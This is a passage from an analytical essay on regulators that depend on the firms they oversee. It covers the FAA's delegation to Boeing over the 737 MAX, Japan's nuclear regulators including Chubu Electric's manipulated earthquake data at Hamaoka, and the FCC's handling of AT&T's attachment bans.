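According to minutes from June 2013, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing lawyer later told the committee that the employees had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But the minutes show that they planned to use the name inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system.

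The most important change came in March 2016. Boeing had designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres, but the new version could also activate in normal flight and move the stabiliser further. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told House staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA office that reviewed pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. House staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

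Boeing told the FAA only part of what it knew about the redesign of MCAS. It failed to submit certification documents on the stronger version, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). But Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*, a report on the inspector general's full audit, notes that Boeing's briefings to various FAA staff mentioned the change while playing it down. FAA pilots also flew the redesigned aircraft in the summer of 2016. Several parts of the agency therefore had some of the facts, but nobody put them together.

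The rules did not always oblige Boeing's unit members to report concerns. After the June 2016 test flight, Boeing reviewed the concern about repeated MCAS activation, concluded that MCAS violated no requirement, and made minor adjustments. Unit members did not have to report that kind of concern. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. One reason was that the process relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

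MCAS is weaker support for Downer's argument than it might seem. Judging bird strikes may take years of experience, but an outside engineer could see the danger in software that repeatedly pushes an aircraft's nose down because one sensor has failed. House staff thought FAA specialists would probably have recognised the risk if they had known the details. But the specialists would have needed better documents. After the first crash, the FAA found that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment Boeing had supplied.

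### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people.

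Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots, with some grounds. Investigators rejected photographs that the Lion Air mechanic offered as proof of the repair, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on the 737, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours on it. Poor maintenance could explain why a sensor failed, but not why one failed sensor could bring down an airliner. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the MAX listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's power over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

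The FAA had more than four months to act between the two crashes. It began to ask Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. Gates reports that the FAA's own study of the system was still under management review when the second aircraft crashed. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. US airlines then went without Boeing's best-selling aircraft for 20 months. So the FAA was able to stop Boeing, at least after two crashes and with other regulators already acting.

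### About 42 overseers for 1,500 unit members

The FAA supervised Boeing's unit through a dedicated office in Seattle. The Joint Authorities team counted 45 staff there in 2019, and the inspector general reported 42 in June 2020 and 47 in a 2021 audit. All three reports put Boeing's unit at about 1,500 members, so the office had one employee for every 32 to 36 of them. Of the 42 staff reported in 2020, only 23 were engineers and three were inspectors. The Joint Authorities team found two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience.

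These numbers are weaker evidence of poor supervision than they seem. If many of the 1,500 did routine checks, as the FAA's stated policy implies, the agency didn't need to watch each of them. A small team may supervise a large one well if it checks the right work, much as a tax office operates without an auditor for every taxpayer.

The evidence that this team did so is poor. Its engineers had to certify designs themselves as well as oversee Boeing, and the 2021 audit found that pressure to meet certification schedules shaped the office's culture. An earlier audit, in 2015, found that FAA inspectors and engineers who supervised ODA units often reported minor problems, such as paperwork errors, but few that could affect critical systems. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff warned that inspections after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. Unions have an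 interest in more jobs for their members, but the FAA's reviews after it approved the MAX the following month did not find the fault in MCAS before the first crash.

### Pressure on the people who sign

Unit members are accountable to the FAA for their decisions, but Boeing pays their salaries. (Outside auditors of AI companies could face a similar conflict if the companies choose and pay them.) Some designees have been even less independent. According to a whistleblower's account published by the Senate Commerce Committee, one man tested General Electric engines for the FAA and was also responsible for preparing them to pass.

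Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two senior managers of the MAX programme knew of the survey and did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. Perceived pressure does not prove that anyone approved something unsafe, but if more than a quarter of respondents worried about reporting it, official complaints probably understate the problem. A 2024 audit by the inspector general refers to 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA.

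In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, 56% of respondents from the aircraft certification service also believed outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One person compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, though, and those with grievances may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents (71%) thought their immediate manager supported safety, so their distrust was mainly of senior leaders.

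House staff point to several cases in which FAA leaders overruled or ignored their experts. While the FAA was certifying Boeing's 787, one of its engineers proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in steel in case they caught fire. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the batteries needed no enclosure. After two batteries failed in January 2013, producing fire and smoke, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required an enclosure. House staff call the FAA's conduct regulatory capture, although understaffing and poor internal communication could explain some of it.

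The FAA has fined Boeing for this kind of interference, but the amounts were small. In February 2021 it assessed $5.4 million because Boeing had failed to keep promises in a 2015 settlement, and Boeing paid about $1.2 million more to settle two cases over pressure on unit members. The total, about $6.6 million, equaled about three hours of Boeing's gross profit in 2018.

### Taking the work back

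After the crashes, the FAA took back one part of the work it had delegated to Boeing, which it was still able to do itself. AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* reports that in November 2019 the agency decided to issue all new MAX airworthiness certificates itself until Boeing's quality control and delivery processes worked properly. The FAA did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems.

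Authority over design approval was harder for the FAA to take back, and Congress had recently pushed for more delegation. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the procedures that followed a 2018 law required the FAA to delegate a finding to Boeing's unit unless the agency could prove a need to keep it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 reversed that emphasis, barring the FAA from delegating certain work on safety-critical features until its staff had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. The 2012 simulator test had called this kind of assumption into question. The Act also allowed larger penalties for companies that pressured unit members.

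When Boeing's ODA came up for renewal in May 2022, the FAA extended it for three years instead of the usual five. The manager of the FAA's Boeing office said he wanted to see more independence, less interference and faster corrective action before the next renewal.

The 2020 Act also required an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA, the panel began work in February 2023 and had 24 members, including people from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers. Its final report made 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing's ODA "still allows opportunities for retaliation" against unit members, and that this affected how well they could do their work.

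By August 2023 FAA officials had asked their superiors to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, because they thought its production quality was steadily improving. The inspector general later found that the FAA's own data showed a decline. Senator Maria Cantwell described this episode in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In this case the FAA misread data it already had, rather than depending on Boeing for the facts.

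A door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, before senior officials could approve the request. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

That failure also raises doubts about how much it helps to have the FAA issue the final certificate. The supplier shipped the fuselage to Boeing in August 2023, when only the FAA could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so an FAA official must have approved the finished aircraft. By the final inspection, other parts cover much of the earlier work, so an inspector from either the FAA or Boeing can miss a serious defect.

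In October 2024 the inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before recovering its authority. The FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025. Cantwell asked the FAA to explain, before it renewed the ODA, how Boeing had met the conditions from 2022. The FAA renewed the ODA in May 2025 for another three years. It let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates from 29 September (FAA, 2025), one day before the deadline for the criteria.

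### What the alternating weeks can show

From then on, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternate weeks, as AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* (2025) reports. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own. Boeing recovered full authority to issue the certificates on 20 July.

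The comparison was sensible because aircraft finished in neighbouring weeks come from the same workers and suppliers, so a gradual change in quality should affect both groups about equally. If Boeing's unit had been approving aircraft that the FAA would have held back, the difference might well have appeared in the findings. The result is therefore some evidence that Boeing's inspectors were not grossly lax.

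The strength of this evidence depends on how many aircraft each side certified and how many problems it found, and the FAA's announcement did not include those numbers. Suppose Boeing finished 38 aircraft a month for eight months, or about 300, and the FAA and Boeing each certified half. If their inspectors were equally good and found an average of one problem per aircraft, each side would expect to find about 150, but chance alone could easily make the totals differ by 30 or so. Boeing's inspectors could then miss one in five of the problems the FAA would have found, and the totals would still look comparable more often than not. With ten problems per aircraft, the trial could detect a gap of about 7%.

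Rare defects are much harder to test for. If one aircraft in 1,000 left the production line with a fault as serious as the door plug, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 300 had such a fault. In that case, the two sides would get identical results on the most important kind of defect, however good or bad their inspections were.

It also matters who recorded the findings, which the FAA did not specify. If FAA inspectors checked the aircraft in both sets of weeks, similar results suggest that Boeing kept up its standards when it signed. If each side recorded its own findings, similar totals might hide different standards, because Boeing's staff could have reported many trivial problems and missed a few important ones.

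Everyone involved in the trial knew whose week it was to issue certificates, and Boeing knew that its authority depended on the outcome. It therefore had a strong reason to be careful, which is somewhat weaker now that the trial is over. The FAA can still withdraw the authority, as it did in 2019, and says it will continue its inspections and audits. It argues that letting Boeing issue certificates again frees FAA inspectors to spend more time on earlier stages of production. Given what the final inspection missed in 2023, this may be a better use of their time, provided they actually spend it there.

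The trial could not test whether Boeing should approve its own designs, because an airworthiness inspection compares an aircraft with its approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so even a perfect inspector would have passed it on every MAX. The inspector should have noticed, however, that a sensor alert required by the design did not work on about 200 of the aircraft Boeing delivered before the first crash. To prevent another MCAS, the FAA has to recognise a dangerous new function while engineers are still designing it. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models.

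## Japan's nuclear regulators: relying on the operators' expertise and data

Japan's nuclear regulators relied on the electricity companies for much of the reasoning and data behind their approvals, though they made the approvals themselves. The FAA, by contrast, let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three of its reactors melted down. The following year Japan replaced its main nuclear regulator with a far more independent one, but in 2026 an inquiry confirmed that another utility, Chubu Electric, had misled the new regulator for years about earthquakes.

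### A safety agency inside the industry ministry

The government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 and put it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. NISA checked utilities' plans to build or decommission plants and tested existing plants regularly, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011). The Nuclear Safety Commission also oversaw nuclear safety, but the division of work between the two bodies was unclear.

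*Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares four inquiries into the accident. The cabinet, the Diet (Japan's parliament) and a private group of prominent citizens each set one up, and TEPCO investigated itself. The private group examined NISA's capabilities most closely. It found that the utilities had far more money and technical knowledge than the agency, and that NISA struggled to build its own expertise because the Japanese civil service encouraged officials to be generalists. An official who rotates in from METI for a few years has little time to learn how a reactor works. An official who expects to return to METI also has a reason not to obstruct its policies.

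This lack of knowledge showed during the emergency. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked whether pumping seawater into a reactor could restart the chain reaction. According to the cabinet's inquiry, neither NISA's deputy head nor the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission gave him a proper answer.

NISA had a technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which carried out inspections. In 2011 the *Mainichi* newspaper obtained documents showing that JNES had copied almost all of an inspection manual, including its layout, from Global Nuclear Fuel Japan, whose fuel rods it was inspecting. It also copied the company's mistakes, including a minimum rod length that differed by 3 to 5 centimetres from the one already reported to the government. JNES later found that it had made the same mistake in three earlier inspections. Its deputy head of inspections at first told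 the newspaper that JNES wrote its own manuals. After the documents came out, he said that JNES could not get the necessary data without the company, and that if it tried to write the manuals alone "we'd be at it all day".

This closely resembles Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture, except that it involves an inspection manual instead of a cost estimate. JNES was supposed to have the expertise that NISA lacked, so NISA had no obvious backup.

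Japan's regional utilities lobbied together through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, though separately they might have given the regulators several different opinions. According to the summary of the Diet's inquiry in *Lessons From Fukushima*, the federation tried to block or delay any view that cast doubt on the safety of existing reactors or the legitimacy of past rules. The utilities wanted to avoid lawsuits and keep their reactors running as much as possible. The regulators had similar worries, because a new safety measure might make the public think the old ones had been inadequate.

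NISA sometimes asked the utilities for favours too. In July 2011 two utilities admitted that they had sent people to public meetings at NISA's request to give the impression of support for nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Turmoil at nuclear regulatory agencies in Japan and U.S*. One of them, Chubu, said NISA had asked it to send employees in 2007. This suggests that influence did not run only from the industry to the regulator. NISA and the utilities were both carrying out a national policy led by METI, and it's hard to tell from an episode like this who was influencing whom.

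### What the Diet commission found

The Diet's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 2012, it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (NAIIC, 2012).

One of its findings concerned a station blackout, in which a plant loses power from both the grid and its own backup generators. The regulators told the operators that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, because it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. They then asked the operators to write the rationale for this decision. In 2011 the earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami flooded the backup generators.

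Here the regulators decided first and then used the operators' expertise to justify the decision, whereas a regulator would normally ask a firm for evidence before deciding. An outsider who later read the file would have found a technical argument and might reasonably have assumed that it came before the decision.

Another finding concerned earthquakes. After Japan revised its seismic guidelines in 2006, NISA told the utilities to check their existing plants against the new version. Both NISA and TEPCO knew that Fukushima Daiichi needed reinforcement to comply. NISA left it to TEPCO to act at its own discretion, and TEPCO decided internally to put off its final report until 2016. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on the three reactors that melted down. (The inquiries disagree about whether this mattered. NAIIC thought the earthquake might have damaged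 the first reactor before the tsunami arrived, but the other three found no sign of critical earthquake damage.)

Unlike Boeing under the FAA's delegation, TEPCO had no authority to approve anything on its regulator's behalf. NISA kept all its powers but set no deadline. A formal delegation produces a list of tasks that an auditor can count, as the inspector general did with Boeing's. When a regulator instead leaves a known problem to the firm's discretion, there may be no record that it ceded any control.

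NAIIC said that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture and delayed needed rules. The utilities did lobby hard, so the term "capture" partly fits. But Carpenter and Moss's definition requires the firm to try to steer the regulator, and an agency that lacks expertise may defer to a firm that makes no such effort. The cabinet's inquiry did not accuse anyone of collusion, but it also found that the regulators were short of staff, technical knowledge and authority over the operators.

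NISA's dependence on the utilities also doesn't explain all of its failures. TEPCO's own inquiry complained that NISA had never told the company about safety guidance for severe accidents that the American nuclear regulator issued after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. TEPCO had a motive to shift the blame, but NAIIC made the same criticism and thought the measures in the guidance might have prevented the accident. In this case NISA had useful information that TEPCO lacked, and it came from a foreign regulator with no stake in Japanese utilities.

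### "Made in Japan"

The English edition of the commission's summary opens with a message from its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. Kurokawa calls the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and finds its fundamental causes in Japanese culture, including reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Much of the foreign press coverage reported this explanation.

Ikeda, in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, points out that the phrase “Made in Japan” does not appear in the Japanese version of NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. The equivalent passage describes a network of regulatory capture that politicians, officials and businessmen built while the economy was growing fast. According to a note in the report, the Japanese text takes precedence where the two versions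 differ. Ikeda objects that capture is an idea from economics and can happen anywhere. American power companies, he says, lobby harder than Japanese ones and regularly sue their regulator. He adds that if the causes were peculiar to the Japanese, the accident would offer no lessons for nuclear plants elsewhere.

Ikeda is not a neutral critic, since he thinks Japan's radiation limits are too strict and that the evacuation did more harm than the radiation. But his argument about culture doesn't depend on those views, and the history of the 737 MAX supports it. FAA managers also delegated most heavily where their staff knew least, and few people would attribute that to reflexive obedience.

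Blaming the accident on national culture also excuses the people who made the particular decisions that the inquiries describe. Someone at NISA, for example, chose not to set TEPCO a deadline. Subordinates did raise an awkward possibility in 2006, when TEPCO's engineers presented a simulation of a tsunami larger than the company had assumed, but senior officials dismissed it as "academic".

Kurokawa's account is more useful where it describes institutions. The Japanese version mentions lifetime employment and promotion by seniority, which affect whom officials can offend without hurting their own careers. A government can change these practices within a single agency, and Japan's government tried to do so in 2012.

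### What the 2012 reform changed

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. Its five commissioners make their own decisions, and the government attached it to the Environment Ministry rather than to METI. Soon after the accident, a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency had urged Japan to make its nuclear regulators more independent.

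The reform also limited staff moves from the NRA to METI or the nuclear industry, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture*. The NRA probably lost little engineering knowledge from the limit on moves to METI, because the officials who rotated through NISA were mostly generalists. Limiting moves to the industry is riskier, since engineers may be reluctant to join an agency if they can't easily leave for industry jobs.

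In 2014 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), bringing its technical experts into the body that made the decisions. (France had long kept its equivalent experts in a separate public institute.) But most of the NRA's first staff came from the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and the merger did not by itself give the NRA its own data, because both it and JNES had depended on the industry's.

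New safety standards, which took effect in July 2013, made preparations for severe accidents compulsory and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. A utility could not restart a reactor until it showed that the reactor met the standards. This reversed TEPCO's position after 2006, when it lost nothing by delaying.

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 15 had resumed operation by September 2026. In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time, for a reactor at Tsuruga. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, Kurokawa complained 13 years after the accident that not much had changed in Japan. That seems too harsh a judgement of the regulator's willingness to keep a reactor shut.

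The NRA's relationship with the operators was still difficult, though. In 2021 its secretariat reported on a team that had met 13 times to discuss how to keep improving safety. According to the report, 原子力規制庁's *「継続的な安全性向上に関する検討チーム」の検討結果* (2021), the team had first hoped to encourage voluntary efforts by the operators. It gave up because the operators had no incentive to look for their own shortcomings, and because they and the regulator did not trust each other. When the report came out, the NRA had been reviewing Chubu's earthquake estimates for seven years.

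### How Chubu made a chosen earthquake look average

Chubu Electric is Japan's third-largest utility (Yamaguchi 2026, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*). Its only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is on the Pacific coast in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu shut the plant down in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015.

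The most important number in such an application is the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must be able to withstand. Engineers estimate it by simulating an earthquake. They model the fault as a surface that breaks piece by piece and calculate how the ground would move at the plant. Part of the calculation uses random numbers, so the same simulated earthquake produces a different seismic wave each time the program runs, and some of these waves shake the plant harder than others.

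Chubu told the NRA that it dealt with this by generating 20 waves at random, averaging them, and using the wave closest to the average as the representative. It used two other methods instead. *浜岡原発の基準地震動データ捏造のはじまりと動機* (2026), an article by the campaign group 原子力資料情報室 (Citizens' Nuclear Information Center), describes both, drawing on a report that Chubu gave the NRA in March 2026. From 2012 at the latest, Chubu kept generating waves until it got a representative close to the one it wanted. Later it picked the wave it wanted and then made or selected 19 others so that this one came out closest to the average.

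Chubu says it adopted the second method because the NRA imposed stricter assumptions. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to treat a fault just west of the plant as active and to assume that earthquakes there could begin 5 kilometres down, rather than 8. An earthquake that starts closer to the surface generally shakes the plant harder. The NRA had used its judgement against the firm's interest, which NISA had often failed to do, but Chubu still controlled how the new assumption was converted into an estimate of shaking.

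A hypothetical example shows how much this control mattered. Suppose the simulated waves for one earthquake average 1,000 gal, a unit of acceleration (gravity is about 981 gal), with a standard deviation of 100. If someone honestly generates a set of 20 waves, its average will typically differ from 1,000 by only about 22 (100 divided by the square root of 20). The averages of two such sets will typically differ from each other by about 32.

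| How the utility gets its 20 waves | Average it submits | Shortfall compared with the typical chance difference of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Generates one set at random | About 1,000 gal | None |
| Generates 100 sets and keeps the lowest | About 945 gal | 1.7 times |
| Picks a wave of 850 gal and fits 19 others around it | About 850 gal | 4.7 times |

In every row, the representative is the wave closest to the average of the submitted set, as the utility says. A reviewer who receives only the 20 waves can check the average and the choice, and both are correct. The proof of cheating is in the waves the utility discarded. More expertise would not have helped the reviewer much with those 20 waves. The reviewer needed either the discarded runs or a fresh set.

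The NRA also had no good basis for comparison. It was reviewing other utilities' applications at the same time, but ground motion depends on the local faults and rock, so a low figure for Hamaoka would not look wrong just because figures elsewhere were higher. Ground motion can differ even within a site. During an earthquake in 2009, soft ground beneath Hamaoka's reactor 5 made it shake almost three times as hard as reactors 1 to 4.

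The NRA accepted 1,200 gal as a reasonable maximum for the plant in September 2023, after nine years of review, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026). An honest calculation might not have produced a much higher number. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center says Chubu also had a 1,200 gal estimate for reactors 1 to 4 from a different method, which the known fraud did not involve. The largest estimate for the fault west of the plant was 1,115 gal. The group suspects that Chubu manipulated its waves to keep them from going far above 1,200 gal, but says this is a guess.

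### The warnings inside Chubu

Employees raised concerns about the data in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA learned of the problem only in February 2025, from an outside tip. Chubu publicly admitted in January 2026 that it might have chosen favourable data, and it appointed a committee of outside lawyers to investigate.

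The committee published its report on 14 September 2026. It examined 225 suspect estimates of ground motion and found improper practices in at least 208 of them, including false explanations and concealment, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived. Staff had felt pressure from senior management because the restart was behind schedule.

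The committee also blamed weaknesses that outsiders usually associate with regulators. *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (若杉, 2026), a blog post by a software engineer who read the report, lists some of them. Chubu's top managers did not understand what the NRA's review involved, and the work was so specialised that the company's internal controls failed. Experts from outside the responsible department checked its work, and whistleblowers had a helpline, but neither safeguard stopped the fraud. Information asymmetry therefore existed within the company as well as between the company and the NRA. If a regulator asks a chief executive to vouch for such data, the chief executive may not be able to check it either.

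The word "capture" therefore describes Hamaoka poorly. The NRA did not share Chubu's view of the earthquake risk, and it demanded harsher assumptions than Chubu wanted. Although the NRA was independent, Chubu's staff were able to lie to it because it relied on them for the calculations. Before 2011, Japan's regulators lacked both independence and data, so it was hard to tell which mattered more. The reform made the regulator much more independent, but the fraud still went on for more than a decade.

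The style of review may have helped Chubu. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes Japanese practice as "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets the operator an assignment and treats a pass as proof of safety. The regulator could instead set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. When the regulator sets assignments, an operator under pressure has an obvious incentive to work backwards from the answer that will pass. Setting objectives might not have helped at Hamaoka, though, because the operator would still have had to calculate how hard the ground might shake.

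### Penalties, and the argument over cross-checks

Chubu said on the day of the report that it would withdraw its applications for both reactors. Its president, Kingo Hayashi, and its chairman, Satoru Katsuno, resigned at the end of September. The company was to book a special loss of 380 billion yen, according to an October headline, *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It also announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno, who was president at the time of the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay, and said a former head of its nuclear civil engineering department would return half of two years' salary.

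Japan could enforce the rules without risking its electricity supply, because Chubu's Hamaoka plant had generated no electricity since 2011 and the country had managed without it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government wanted more reactors running, but it could still pursue restarts at other companies' plants. If Chubu had been the only nuclear operator, the same fraud would have cast doubt on every reactor in Japan, and keeping them all shut would have been a much harder decision.

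By late November the argument had moved on to how the NRA should check such data in future. On 24 November Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, asked the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, to have the authority run its own analyses, known as cross-checks. The party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, reported the exchange in *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026). Tatsumi said that, according to the inquiry, Chubu had feared an NRA cross-check more than anything else, and that some of the misconduct would not have happened if the NRA had run them. Yamanaka replied that the authority was considering whether to require operators to keep important data traceable, but would not run cross-checks.

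A regulator can have respectable reasons for refusing to redo an operator's calculations. The operator is responsible for the safety of its plant, and a regulator that recalculates everything may start to defend the result as its own work. The regulator may also lack the staff. Even two honest teams can get different answers if they use different models, which could lead to years of argument.

But the NRA could check for this particular fraud without a rival model, by running Chubu's own model with new random numbers. In the invented example, a single fresh set of 20 would make the 850 gal figure look very suspicious. The 945 gal figure could be due to chance in one case, but if the NRA reran ten cases and every one was low by that much, the combined shortfall would be more than five times what chance typically produces. The committee found misconduct in over 90% of the suspect estimates,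 so even a small random sample of them would have contained many bad ones.

Traceable data would also help. If Chubu had kept every run, an inspector could have seen that it generated far more than 20 waves, and the committee might have been able to judge the last 17 cases. But the firm keeps the records, so an engineer who wants a particular answer can experiment first and start recording later. The NRA could address this fairly easily by choosing the starting value for the random numbers itself, after the operator had fixed everything else in the model. The operator could then no longer keep rerunning the model until it liked the result, and anyone with the same inputs could repeat the calculation.

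As of early December 2026, Yamanaka's refusal stands. When the committee reported, Hamaoka 3 and 4 were among 17 reactors at some stage of the restart process. The NRA has to decide how far to trust the figures for the other 15.

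## The FCC and AT&T: a telephone monopoly that held the technical knowledge

Unlike Japan's Hamaoka plant, the American telephone network could not be shut down while a regulator argued about data. For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned most of it. AT&T's Bell System included 22 local operating companies, a long-distance department, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Laboratories. By the end of 1979 it had more than a million employees, and only the federal government employed more Americans. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934, regulated AT&T's interstate service. No other American case comes closer to a single national firm that ran the system, built the equipment and employed most of the experts.

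According to a Department of Justice court filing, there were about 1,705 small independent telephone companies. The FCC might have compared AT&T with them, but their trade association sided with AT&T in both of the main disputes about other firms' equipment.

### Hush-A-Phone

Telephone companies filed tariffs with the FCC that set out their prices and conditions of service. AT&T's tariffs barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T wrote this rule and the FCC let it stand, so an inventor who objected had to persuade the FCC that the rule was unreasonable.

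The Hush-A-Phone Corporation filed a complaint with the FCC in December 1948. Since 1921 it had sold a cup that snapped onto a telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. The FCC held hearings in January 1950, heard final arguments in November 1951, and dismissed the complaint four years later.

The FCC didn't accept everything AT&T told it. The telephone companies argued that the clumsy device would cause people to leave telephones off the hook, but the FCC called this "largely conjectural" and found no physical damage to the network. The only remaining objection was that a user who pressed the cup to the face sounded up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted. The FCC still concluded that the device harmed the telephone system. The economic historian Peter Temin describes the FCC of the 1940s and 1950s as eager to accept tenuous arguments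 of this kind.

An appeals court overturned the decision on 8 November 1956. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that a customer could get the same muffled effect with a cupped hand, and that the effect touched only the two people talking. Customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The procedure also seemed unfair to Bazelon, because AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

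Practice changed slowly after 1956, the year that Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, calls a turning point in telecommunications. In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did no harm, but AT&T wrote the new tariff and so still decided what counted as harmful. The tariff still prohibited direct electrical connections and devices that linked a telephone line to another communications system. The FCC let it take effect, and for years cited these prohibitions to people who enquired about attachments.

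### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. When an operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, the device connected the telephone to a two-way radio, so people on oil rigs, for example, could call their families. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

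Carter sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and in 1966 the courts sent the tariff dispute to the FCC, citing the agency's special expertise. The FCC's telephone staff, in its Common Carrier Bureau, had less expertise than the judges supposed. History of Computer Communications reports that the bureau lacked the resources and expertise to make sense of 55 companies' submissions to a separate inquiry about computers, so it hired the Stanford Research Institute in early 1968.

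But the bureau's chief, Bernard Strassburg, did not need the expertise of AT&T's engineers to question them more effectively. According to Temin, he required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience the people who used it. A hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm, but he would still have kept the general ban because he feared that other devices might cause serious damage.

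AT&T defended the ban by citing what it called its system responsibility. It argued that if one company has to make every call work, that company must control every part of the system. It reasonably worried that if several firms owned the parts, each could blame another for a fault, and that makers of outside equipment might resist improvements that would make their products obsolete.

On 26 June 1968, the FCC nevertheless struck down the ban. Commissioner Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote that there had been "no adequate showing" that AT&T needed to prohibit harmless devices. AT&T could still exclude harmful equipment, set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed. AT&T might not have known that the Carterfone was harmless, but that was no defence, because it had barred the device regardless of its effects.

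### The Academy review and the protective devices

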